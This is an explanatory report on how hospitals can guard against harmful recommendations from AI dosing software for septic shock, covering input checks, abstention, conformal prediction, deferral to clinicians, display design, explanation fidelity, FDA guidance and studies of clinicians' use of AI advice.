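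Problems with how people used the devices were rare but more often harmful. They made up 18 of the 266 events (7%), and 10 of the 18 injured someone, compared with 33 of the 248 events that began with the device. Harm was therefore about four times as likely, although with so few events the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.5 to 7. In five cases, people having a heart attack used a home heart monitor that reported a normal rhythm. The device could not detect heart attacks, and at least one of these people delayed seeking help because of the result. Checking the data would not have prevented this, because the recording may have been good.

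Some of the injuries began with a wrong entry or setting. Incorrectly entered data put a biopsy marker in the wrong place, and surgeons had to remove it. In radiotherapy, a calibration curve that used the wrong kind of density exposed seven patients to more radiation than their doctors intended. This resembles the mistake with pounds and kilograms, where a valid number also had the wrong meaning.

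These reports don't reliably show how often each problem occurs. Cohen (2025) examined the same FDA database for about 950 devices and found it insufficient for properly assessing their safety. Only five of the 266 events involved software that calculates drug doses, so the reports provide little evidence about which problems would be most common with a vasopressor model.

### Patients unlike the training data

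Even correct and complete data may describe a patient unlike almost anyone in the training records. Most models produce an answer anyway. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complains in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). Out-of-distribution detection addresses this problem by measuring how much a new input differs from the training data and withholding the model's output if the difference is too large.

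*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors would suspect it. COMPOSER first condenses a patient's measurements into a shorter list of numbers, then compares the list with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the list does not fit these examples closely enough, the software labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. Otherwise, a neural network calculates the score.

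The researchers trained and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients from two US health systems. It gave a score in 75% to 86% of the time windows. In the intensive care unit of a hospital that had supplied no training data, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that would be about one false alarm an hour instead of six. COMPOSER also processes its input differently from the ordinary network, which may account for some of the improvement.

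A detector like this might withhold its score from the sickest patients, because they are rare in most training data. Shashikumar and colleagues kept separate collections for patients with and without sepsis to control how often the software rejected each group. In intensive care, it withheld the score in 12% to 14% of windows for patients with sepsis and 25% to 28% of windows for patients without it. Across the groups of patients they tested, a median of 1.1% of those with sepsis received no score during the period when a warning would have been useful.

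This would be harder for vasopressors. The data used by Raghu and colleagues included few patients with the most severe organ failure, so a detector would probably withhold advice for many such patients. Withholding it would be correct, but these patients' doctors are the most likely to want a second opinion.

Detectors of this kind measure only how unusual the input is. If the laboratory files one patient's results under another's name, the combined record may look ordinary, and the detector will accept it.

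Shashikumar and colleagues also admit that it is not obvious how clinicians should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that one with many missing values leads to new blood tests. A sudden rise in the overall rate of indeterminate cases may also mean that the laboratory has new equipment or that the hospital is admitting different patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin therefore list the rates of abstention and out-of-distribution input among the figures a hospital should review, and say that it could respond by restricting or suspending the model.

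### A fixed limit on the dose

After the model has run, software can check its recommendation. The simplest control is a fixed limit, such as blocking any change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in vasopressor dose, the threshold Jia and colleagues used to count hazardous jumps. A fixed limit is easy to program, test and explain, but it allows changes just below the threshold.

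Jia and colleagues represent each of the model's five dose levels by its median: 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. The table shows the four possible jumps to the top level.

| Dose before the jump | Change on moving to 0.786 | Above the 0.75 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.786 | Yes |
| 0.04 | 0.746 | No |
| 0.135 | 0.651 | No |
| 0.27 | 0.516 | No |

For a 70 kg patient, the top dose level is about 55 micrograms a minute. The limit blocks this dose for a patient receiving no vasopressor but allows it for one already receiving 2.8 micrograms a minute, even though that is an almost twentyfold increase and the danger is nearly the same. The limit also fails for decreases, since it allows a drop from 55 to 2.8 micrograms a minute.

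Using medians adds a further error. The second level covers doses from 0.002 to 0.079, and the top level covers doses from 0.45 to about 1. Software that compares medians calculates an increase from 0.01 to 1 as 0.746 instead of 0.99, and allows it. The same software would block a first dose of 0.45 because it counts that dose as 0.786. In a hospital, the limit should therefore use the pump's current rate and the exact dose ordered.

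Lowering the limit to 0.5 would catch all four jumps, but one of them, from 0.27 to 0.786, is a change a doctor might reasonably make over four hours in a patient who is getting worse. Limiting the ratio of the new dose to the old one has other problems. Going from 0.04 to 0.135 more than triples the dose but adds less than 0.1, and the ratio is undefined when the old dose is zero.

Any limit on dose changes involves a trade-off between stopping errors and allowing emergency treatment. A hard block would have stopped the large changes that clinicians made for 60 patients in Jia and colleagues' test data. Some of those changes were probably deliberate responses to a collapse in blood pressure or a quick recovery. A soft limit lets the doctor proceed after confirming the dose or giving a reason, but it still depends on the doctor's attention.

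A hospital could combine a hard block on what the model can recommend with a soft limit on what a doctor can order. The model would then never recommend an extreme change, but a doctor could still order one. The disadvantage is that the model would be no help in the few emergencies where a large change is right.

### Withholding uncertain answers

A fixed limit is the same for every patient. Abstention can instead depend on how reliable the model is likely to be for the patient in question. Usually, the software withholds the answer when the model's confidence is below a chosen level. Two figures describe the result:

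coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

error rate among answered cases = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and its developers withhold its 200 least confident answers, 60 of which are wrong. Coverage, the share of cases the model answers, falls to 80%. Of the 800 answers left, 40 are wrong, so the error rate among answered cases falls from 10% to 5%.

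Whether patients benefit depends on how doctors handle the other 200 cases, which they now decide without the model's advice. If doctors get 50 of these wrong and follow the model on the cases it answers, there are 90 errors in total, 10 fewer than before. If they get 70 wrong, there are 110, and patients would have been better off if the model had answered every case. This could easily happen, because cases that are difficult for a model are often difficult for people too. The error rate among answered cases is 5% either way, so developers who publish only that figure leave out the doctors' errors on the other cases, which determine whether abstention helps.

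Average accuracy can also hide which errors remain. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) describes a model for finding abnormalities in endoscopy images. On gastrointestinal images with a different resolution, its accuracy rose from 68% when it answered every case to 85% when it answered only the most confident quarter. Most of this gain came from recognising normal images. Among the cases it answered, the model still missed 39% of the abnormal ones, compared with 54% when it answered everything. The model could save experts some time on normal images, but most of the work of finding disease remained in the three quarters of cases it left to them.

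Abstention also requires confidence scores that reflect how likely the model is to be right. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025) tested a language model that suggests which medicines older patients could stop taking. Allowing the model to abstain improved accuracy only marginally, because its confidence never fell below 54%, even when it was wrong.

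### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is a way to deal with poorly calibrated confidence. Developers measure how wrong the model tends to be on patients whose outcomes they already know, instead of trusting the model's own confidence figure. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to predictions about critically ill patients.

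In the most common version, split conformal prediction, developers keep some past patients out of training as a calibration set. For each of these patients, they calculate a score that is high when the model's output fits the true answer badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest score as their cut-off. In general, with n patients and a tolerated failure rate α, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

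For a new patient with data X, the software tries each possible answer and keeps those with scores no higher than the cut-off. They form a set, C(X). If Y is the true answer, then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The set contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − α, which is 90% in the example. This holds if the new patient and the calibration patients are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same population in no special order. When all 100 scores are ranked, the new patient's score is then equally likely to take any place, and in 90 of these places it is no higher than the cut-off. The argument works for any model, but a bad model will produce larger and less useful sets.

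If the question is whether a patient has sepsis, the set may contain "yes", "no" or both. When it contains both, the software has in effect abstained. The 90% guarantee covers all patients together, so the single answers can be less reliable than that. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients get a set with both answers, which always contains the truth, and the other half get a single answer. If the sets fail for 100 patients, as the target allows, all 100 are among the 500 who got a single answer, so one in five of those answers is wrong.

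The average can similarly hide poor results in a subgroup. If the set contains the correct answer for 92% of 900 patients with healthy kidneys but only 72% of 100 patients on dialysis, the overall figure is exactly 90%, and the guarantee holds. Developers can calibrate separately for each group, but they need enough patients in every group and must know in advance which groups matter.

The guarantee no longer holds when the data drift. If a hospital starts admitting sicker patients or changes how it measures lactate, new scores may tend to be higher than the old ones, and the ranking argument fails. Drift can also make simpler thresholds unreliable. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography model on 9,266 current cases at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect care, the data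 had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating.

A more basic obstacle for vasopressors is that calibration requires a true answer, such as whether the patient turned out to have sepsis, and no record contains the correct dose. Records show only the dose that a doctor chose and what happened next. Developers could instead predict something measurable, such as the patient's blood pressure an hour after a given dose. But the records show this only for doses that doctors gave, so the guarantee would not apply to the unusual doses that cause the most concern.

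### Passing difficult cases to a clinician

In deferral, software divides cases between the model and a clinician. Google DeepMind (2023) presented an early deferral system, CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to leave the decision to clinicians. For each past case, it needs only the model's confidence, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. On a set of British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In screening for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested. These results were calculated from past cases, and Google DeepMind described the medical settings as hypothetical.

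Radiologists in Germany had already used a form of deferral in routine breast screening between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software labelled 57% of the examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and gave no prediction for the other 42%. Two radiologists still read every examination. If a radiologist using the software judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, the software marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

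With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. They saw the alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had labelled normal. Those 20 would have been missed at that screening if the clinics had let the software dismiss such examinations on its own, but Eisemann and colleagues estimate that detection would still have been 17% higher than without the software.

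This study is much stronger evidence than a simulation because it was large and took place in ordinary clinics, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and they used it more often for examinations that it had labelled normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but an adjustment cannot rule out every other difference. Because a "normal" label is also advice, it may have led radiologists to look less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with this label and 30 seconds on those without a prediction, although the labelled examinations were probably easier. Detection rates do not measure how many cancers both the radiologists and the software missed.

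Uncertain cases can also go to a second model before they reach a person. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes an extension of COMPOSER in which a language model searches the clinical notes for evidence of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, but only when the sepsis score is close to the alarm threshold. This reduced false alarms, and the system performed about as well on current patients as on past records. The notes contain information that the first model did not receive, so the second check is at least partly independent of the first.

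### Hiding advice that is likely to mislead

Software can also withhold advice when clinicians would probably do better without it. Whether they would do better depends on the clinicians as well as the model, so researchers have to observe both.

In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with a model's advice and once without, two weeks apart. The advice raised their accuracy from 87% to 96%. It corrected a mistake in 833 of the 8,000 readings, but in 132 it misled a clinician who had been right without it. Those 132 were almost half of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with advice. The advice misled clinicians most often when the model's confidence was low, even though the screen showed this and the researchers had warned them about such cases. In interviews afterwards, none of the clinicians believed that the model had misled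 them.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the software had hidden its advice whenever it estimated the probability of a tear at between about 10% and 88%. Its estimate fell in that range for only 16 of the 200 scans.

| | All advice shown | Uncertain advice hidden (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician misled | 132 | 77 |
| Clinician corrected | 833 | 806 |
| All mistakes | 290 | 265 |

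Hiding advice on 8% of the scans would have prevented 42% of the misleading events and lost only 3% of the corrections, but it would have reduced total mistakes by just 9%. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the range from the same readings they used to estimate the benefit, and no clinician repeated the test with the advice hidden.

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated the use of an auditor model that hid another model's predictions when they were likely to be wrong or uncertain. The simulation was based on emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. One prediction model estimated at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another estimated at discharge whether a patient would return within 30 days. The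 simulated clinicians followed some of the visible predictions, but only those indicating that a patient was sicker than they had thought.

The table shows how well each arrangement separated patients who had the outcome from those who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the range for three versions of the auditor. The last row uses an artificial model that looks up the right answer 95% of the time.

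| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | All advice shown | Some advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Triage, Vanderbilt, artificial model | 0.772 | 0.948 | 0.941 | 0.772–0.842 |

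Hiding the model's advice helped when clinicians were better than the model, as they were at discharge. At triage the model was better, and hiding some of its advice removed much of the benefit. In the Boston discharge task, clinicians did best with no advice, so the right safeguard there would be to leave the model off. A hospital therefore has to know whether its clinicians or the model perform better on a task before hiding any advice. These results depend on simple rules for how clinicians respond, which Brown and colleagues based on earlier research and the opinion of an emergency physician.

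Real clinicians would also notice when advice was missing and draw conclusions from it. Brown and colleagues warn that if doctors learn that the software hides its doubtful predictions, they may trust the visible ones more than they should. They may also misunderstand a blank. In the sepsis model, the lowest vasopressor level is "none", so a doctor could take an empty field as advice to give no drug, when the software has only withheld a recommendation.

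## Designing the display so that a recommendation can be checked

A doctor can catch a bad recommendation only if the screen makes the problem visible. Jia and colleagues attribute five of their 19 causes of a sudden dose change to the user interface. They suggest that design specialists develop it with doctors and nurses. Their list of causes shows what the screen needs to contain, though they do not specify its design.

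### From causes to screen elements

Suppose the model recommends the top vasopressor level for the 70 kg patient who is receiving 7 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute. The new rate would be 55 micrograms a minute, an increase of 0.69 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A fixed limit of 0.75 on the increase would let this through, so the doctor would have to catch it. The table shows what the doctor would need to see.

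| Screen element | Example | Causes it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Patient identity | Name, date of birth, hospital number and bed | Another patient's data entered |
| Input values with units and times | Weight 70 kg, 06:10; lactate 4.1, 03:40 | Corrupted data; wrong values or units; another patient's test results; incorrect test results |
| Current dose beside the recommended dose | 7 → 55 micrograms a minute | Doctor's failure to check the current dose |
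| Size of the change | 48 micrograms a minute more, almost 8 times the current rate | Acceptance of an abrupt change |
| Uncertainty | Only 6 similar patients received this dose | Insufficient input; unsuitable training data |
| Alternatives | Staying at 7 scores almost as well | Acceptance of an abrupt change; crude reward |
| Known exclusions | Not for children or for patients whose treatment may be withdrawn | Unsuitable training data |

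Jia and colleagues trained the model without data from children, patients whose doctors may have been withdrawing treatment, or patients with no record of their fluid intake, so it has learned nothing about these groups.

The display should show the pump rate as well as the dose per kilogram. Entering the weight in pounds raised the pump rate from 7 to 15.4, although the model had recommended the same dose per kilogram that the patient was already getting. A screen that showed only doses per kilogram could have displayed no change.

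The screen can also show each input next to its earlier values, so the doctor can make the same comparison as a delta check. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a sepsis display that draws a line chart for each measurement, marks abnormal values in red and adds an arrow for the change over the last four hours. Clinicians who commented on the design found these charts highly usable, particularly compared with existing hospital records.

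A recommendation can go out of date while the doctor is reading it. If the nurse has lowered the infusion from 12 to 7 since the software calculated the dose, the screen should remove the old recommendation and show that a new one is coming. With only a timestamp, the doctor would have to work out whether anything has changed.

Seven elements are a lot to read at a bedside. The FDA advises developers to show the information most important to the decision first and keep further detail available. For a vasopressor, the patient's identity, the two pump rates and the size of the change should always be visible, while the full list of inputs can be one click away. But a doctor may never open that list, so the software should show suspicious inputs on the main screen, such as a weight that has doubled since last week.

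This screen would do little about the six causes that arise while the nurse gives the drug, such as a kinked line. Most of it is also information for users, the weakest class in the ISO ranking.

### Evidence about the patient and explanations of the model

An explanation is information about why the model produced a recommendation, shown with that recommendation. It is different from evidence about the patient, and a good explanation can accompany bad advice.

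Suppose the laboratory has filed another patient's lactate of 6 under this patient's name. A chart of the inputs behind the model's recommended dose would correctly show lactate as the main one. The doctor would probably find this sensible, since doctors worry about high lactate, but the dose would be wrong for this patient. To discover the error, the doctor would have to open the laboratory report and notice, for example, a collection time when this patient was in the scanner.

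A verifiable explanation directs the clinician to the original evidence so that they can check the advice. The lactate chart would do this if clicking on "lactate" opened the report, with the time of the sample and the name on the label.

### What common explanations show

The most familiar kind of explanation is feature importance, which ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. According to *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022), clinicians consistently ask for it because they can compare the highest-ranked inputs with their own reasoning.

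SHAP, a widely used method, divides the change in a model's estimate among its inputs, using a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Suppose a model estimates, on average, a 20% chance that a patient will need a vasopressor. Adding only this patient's low blood pressure raises the estimate to 50%, adding only the high lactate raises it to 30%, and adding both raises it to 70%. Blood pressure contributes 30 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 35. Lactate contributes 10 or 20 points and gets 15. Together they account for the whole rise of 50 points. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order or approximates that average. The result shows how the inputs moved the estimate, but not whether the blood pressure reading was right.

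For images, the equivalent is a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most influenced the output. It can reveal that a model is responding to a label in the corner of an X-ray instead of the lung. But even when the map highlights the right part of the lung, the doctor still doesn't know how that area affected the output. Jia and colleagues caution that highlighted regions may not correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

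Showing similar past cases is closer to how doctors talk to each other. The screen might show that most of 40 comparable patients received less than 10 micrograms a minute, which would make a recommendation of 55 stand out. But the software selects the comparable patients, and it may match them on blood pressure and lactate but not on a recent brain haemorrhage. The cases also show what doctors usually did, which may not have been best.

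A doctor can soon test a short-term prediction. If the screen predicts a mean arterial pressure of 68 an hour after a small increase in dose and the pressure is still 55, the doctor knows that something is wrong with the prediction, the infusion or the diagnosis. The doctor can't test a predicted chance of being alive in 90 days this way. Either prediction can be badly wrong for a dose that doctors seldom gave.

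For a model like the AI Clinician, the screen can also show the value gap:

gap = estimated value of the recommended dose − estimated value of the alternative

Sivaraman and colleagues found that the AI Clinician often gives several treatments similar values. Their version scores survival as 100 and death as −100. If p is the probability of survival, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the value is

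100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

A gap of 2 points is then a difference of one percentage point in estimated survival. If two doses differ by that little, a doctor who prefers the smaller one has little reason to switch, and the screen should make this clear instead of presenting one dose as the best. Doctors should also be cautious about a large gap, because the values are estimates from past records. One clinician in the study took them for observed outcomes and asked, "This higher score means that they had better outcomes?"

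Language models can attach source links to their statements. If a summary mentions a previous reaction to a drug, the doctor can open the note that recorded it. The link can serve as a verifiable explanation if it leads to the exact passage and that passage supports the statement. However, a doctor who checks every link may still miss an allergy that the summary left out. For drug information, the FDA recommends displaying the source prominently and linking to an up-to-date version.

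### When an explanation misstates the model's reasoning

Some models are simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. In a logistic regression, for instance, the weights show exactly how each input contributes to the prediction. Neural networks usually need a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards, and this explanation can be wrong about the model. An explanation's fidelity, or faithfulness, is how closely it matches what the model does.

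One such method trains a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. Developers can measure its fidelity as the share of cases in which the two agree, but that share doesn't show which cases they disagree on. If the original makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them abrupt, a surrogate that agrees with it on 95% could match all the ordinary recommendations and none of the abrupt ones. Explanations drawn from the surrogate would then be least reliable for the abrupt recommendations, which are the ones a doctor most needs explained.

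Another danger is choosing an explanation because it looks right. For their sepsis display, Sivaraman and colleagues chose a combination of classifier and SHAP partly because it gave more "clinically sensible explanations" than the alternatives they tried. They acknowledge that the choice of method can change the conclusions people draw. A sensible-looking chart is easier to use, but choosing a method for that reason could hide a faulty pattern the model had learned.

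Developers can test a saliency map by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it does not depend on what the model learned. A language model's written reasons are hard to test this way, and they may be fluent and medically correct without describing what led to the answer. A link to the patient's record is more useful to a doctor than these reasons, because the doctor can check the record without knowing how the model works.

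Some researchers want only interpretable models in safety-critical work. Jia and colleagues prefer an interpretable model when it performs about as well as a less interpretable one, but in their example it did not. They compared models that predict whether a patient on a ventilator will be ready to breathe without it in the next hour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a neural network scored 0.923 and logistic regression, the more interpretable model, scored 0.827. Even a simple model can become hard to follow when it has dozens of inputs.

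### A chart that cannot show a sudden change in dose

Jia and colleagues included an interpretability barrier to help the doctor make an informed final decision. The barrier relies on a feature-importance chart, which is a clear example of an explanation that does not suit the hazard it is meant to guard against.

To make the chart, the researchers trained two surrogate models, one to imitate the retrained model and one to imitate the clinicians in the records. Each predicted only whether a patient would get a vasopressor. They then shuffled the values of one input at a time across patients and measured how much this worsened the predictions. The organ-failure score mattered most for both surrogates. Blood pressure and white blood cell count also ranked high, and gender ranked low.

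The surrogates treat every dose above zero as the same. The table shows the effect on four pairs of consecutive doses, in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| Consecutive doses | What remains after discarding the size of the dose |
|---|---|
| 0, then 0.04 | No, then yes |
| 0, then 0.786 | No, then yes |
| 0.04, then 0.786 | Yes, then yes |
| 0.27, then 0.27 | Yes, then yes |

The chart does not distinguish a cautious start from a jump to the top dose level, or an almost twentyfold increase from no change. It also summarises the whole dataset, so a doctor would see the same bars for every patient. The doctor therefore could not tell from the chart that the dose on the screen is an abrupt change.

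Jia and colleagues state that they were interested in whether the model recommends a vasopressor, not how much. The chart is useful for that purpose. It would have exposed a model that relied heavily on gender, which developers should want to know before a hospital tries the system. But it should not be counted as a control on the size of the dose. Displaying "7 → 55" would protect much better against an abrupt change in dose, even though it explains nothing about the model.

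In the 2022 paper, Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable in arguing that a system is safe but are not sufficient, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. They use feature importance to show that the ventilator model relies on clinically relevant inputs, and they examine influential training examples to decide which patients to exclude.

Jia and colleagues also suggest that counterfactuals could help at the bedside. A counterfactual is a slightly altered version of the patient that would change the model's answer. For a 78-year-old woman whom the model predicted would still need the ventilator, the smallest alteration that reversed the prediction changed five inputs. One version included a successful breathing trial, but also a faster breathing rate and a lower blood oxygen level. The example shows where the model's answer changes. A doctor who read it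 as a treatment plan could do harm, because lowering a patient's oxygen would not make her ready to breathe alone. Jia and colleagues intend counterfactuals only to draw attention to relevant information, and they had not tried them in practice.

### How clinicians used a sepsis display

To see how clinicians use such displays, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians from one US hospital system to treat four patients on screen while thinking aloud. The patient data came from real records, and a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician generated the recommendations. The screen showed no recommendation for the first patient and a recommendation in words for the second. For the third, it added a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the model's description of the patient. For the fourth, it replaced that chart with one of five possible treatments, showing the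 model's score for each and how often past clinicians had chosen it.

The explanations affected clinicians' opinions more than their decisions. On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with words alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Yet they chose the model's full treatment in about 42% of cases whichever version they saw, compared with 33% without advice, a difference of about two in the 24 decisions per display. Clinicians also found cases harder with the chart of treatments than with no advice.

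Agreement rates leave out much of how the clinicians used the advice. Seven ignored it throughout, three either followed it or dismissed it, and two accepted some part of it every time. The other 12 adapted it. They might start the vasopressor but add fluid that the model had not recommended, or agree with the treatment but postpone it for two hours. One liked being given an exact amount of fluid once the general plan seemed right, because it meant "one less decision". A display that offers only "accept" and "reject" would not suit these clinicians, and it would leave the hospital with a poor record of what they did.

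The chart of measurements confused some participants. One could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, should favour fluids over a vasopressor. The chart could not have answered this because it showed only why the software had put the patient in one of its 750 states. The recommendation came from a separate calculation of which treatment was best in that state. The chart of treatments related more directly to the decision and helped some clinicians compare options. One gave up a plan to restart vasopressors, partly because the chart showed that few others had done so. Three participants worried that showing common practice would steer inexperienced clinicians towards common errors.

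This study gives a good picture of how clinicians think, but it is weak evidence about safety. Nobody knew the right treatment, so following the advice could have been good or bad. The researchers had also chosen cases in which the model disagreed with most past clinicians, and they always presented the displays in the same order, so practice may explain some of the differences. The study is even weaker evidence about sudden dose changes, because participants could choose only to increase a treatment, decrease it or leave it alone. Someone who increased a vasopressor slightly would have given the same answer as someone who raised it eightfold.

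### Showing uncertainty

Many clinicians dealt with uncertainty by looking for more information. In the same study, 11 mentioned bedside checks that the model could not use, such as raising the patient's legs or doing an ultrasound scan to see whether fluid would help. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), which examined how clinicians use AI information in decisions about fluids and vasopressors, similarly found that they often gave a small trial treatment and watched the result, and that moderate risk scores helped them decide what to find out next. An uncertainty display can support this by suggesting a useful next step as well as showing a percentage.

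The doctor's next step depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the lactate result is missing, the doctor can order one. If two doses have almost the same value, more data about the patient may not separate them, and the doctor can reasonably start with the smaller change. If few past patients received the recommended dose, the estimate is weak. For example, if 5 of 6 similar patients survived on it, the survival rate is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%. With 500 survivors out of 600, the rate is the same but the interval is only about 80% to 86%. A screen that shows only "83%" looks the same in both cases. The display by Sivaraman and colleagues gave no value for treatments that clinicians had chosen five times or fewer.

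Researchers agree less about how people respond to such information. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that users felt less confident in their decisions when the display showed the uncertainty of a forecast, whereas earlier research had found the opposite. Confidence was not significantly related to how well users performed, so lower confidence does not show that the display made decisions worse. Feeling less sure is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain. The task was planning staff shifts, and a doctor treating septic shock may respond differently.

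*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) cites research suggesting that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex or fits badly into their work, and treat the output as simply right or wrong. In the knee-scan experiment, the advice misled clinicians most often when the model's confidence was low, even though the screen showed that low confidence. A short statement beside a recommended vasopressor dose, such as "few similar patients received this dose", is probably easier to use than a probability distribution, but developers would have to test both.

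### Leaving out the recommendation

A display can also give the doctor information without recommending a treatment. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on mock consultations about diabetes and childbirth, in which clinicians used simulated AI tools and actors played the patients. Of the six arrangements tested, clinicians generally preferred the one that highlighted relevant facts and risks, such as rupture of the womb, but recommended no treatment. They disliked black-and-white answers to complicated questions, and some found a longer, conversational version too wordy.

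Lawton and colleagues recommend that AI tools provide only information until lawmakers revise product liability. Clinicians currently expect to take the blame for harm, and they may later have to justify in court why they rejected a recommendation. The concern is reasonable, but the study measured clinicians' preferences, which may differ from what protects patients.

A vasopressor display that gave information but no recommended dose would prevent sudden changes caused by a doctor accepting an abrupt dose from the model. It would also remove the dosing advice the model was built to give. The information could still mislead, because a doctor who sees a 90% risk of collapse calculated from another patient's lactate may raise the dose sharply without any recommendation.

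### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the display can also affect whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA's current guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, sets out four criteria that software must meet to fall outside the definition. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without directing it. The fourth criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

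To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. They should list the inputs and explain how to obtain them and what quality is needed. They should also describe in plain language how the software works, which data they used and how well it performed in validation. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected values. Most of this information can be in the product's labelling, but the patient facts and data warnings have to reach the clinician with the recommendation. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use another approach if it allows the same review.

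One of the FDA's examples, a hypothetical tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, shows how much detail the agency expects. The developers trained the tool on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and provide a summary of its performance. The decision is not urgent, so users have time to assess the studies. The tool still fails the fourth criterion because clinicians cannot tell which information it took from the record, whether the developers kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

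A vasopressor model for septic shock is unlikely to meet this criterion, however good its display. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet it, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check the recommendation and automation bias increases under time pressure. The FDA lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device. By contrast, software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids can fall outside the definition of a device if it meets the other requirements.

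Covington points out that the FDA has not defined exactly when a decision becomes urgent. The guidance treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours as a device, so a decision about a dose that takes effect within minutes would presumably count as urgent.

Software that fails the test is a device that the FDA can regulate, but it is not banned. Passing depends mainly on what the developers intend and what information they supply, although the FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can carry out the review. A tool could therefore pass even if no one has measured how often clinicians catch its mistakes.

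## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong recommendations?

In most experiments on this question, clinicians assess cases with advice that is sometimes wrong, and the researchers count how often they follow it. If only some of the clinicians see explanations, the researchers can compare the groups to measure the explanations' effect.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes how an explanation could work as a safeguard. The doctor sees a recommendation for an unsafe dose, reads the explanation, and rejects the advice after noticing a flaw in the explanation or finding nothing that would justify such an unusual dose. This can fail if the doctor never looks at the explanation, finds it convincing, or notices something odd but follows the advice anyway.

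### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the vasopressor example. In a London simulation centre, 38 intensive care doctors each treated six patients with sepsis, 228 cases in total. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose fluid and norepinephrine doses for the next hour, saw the software's recommended doses on a large screen with four explanations, and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the software's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

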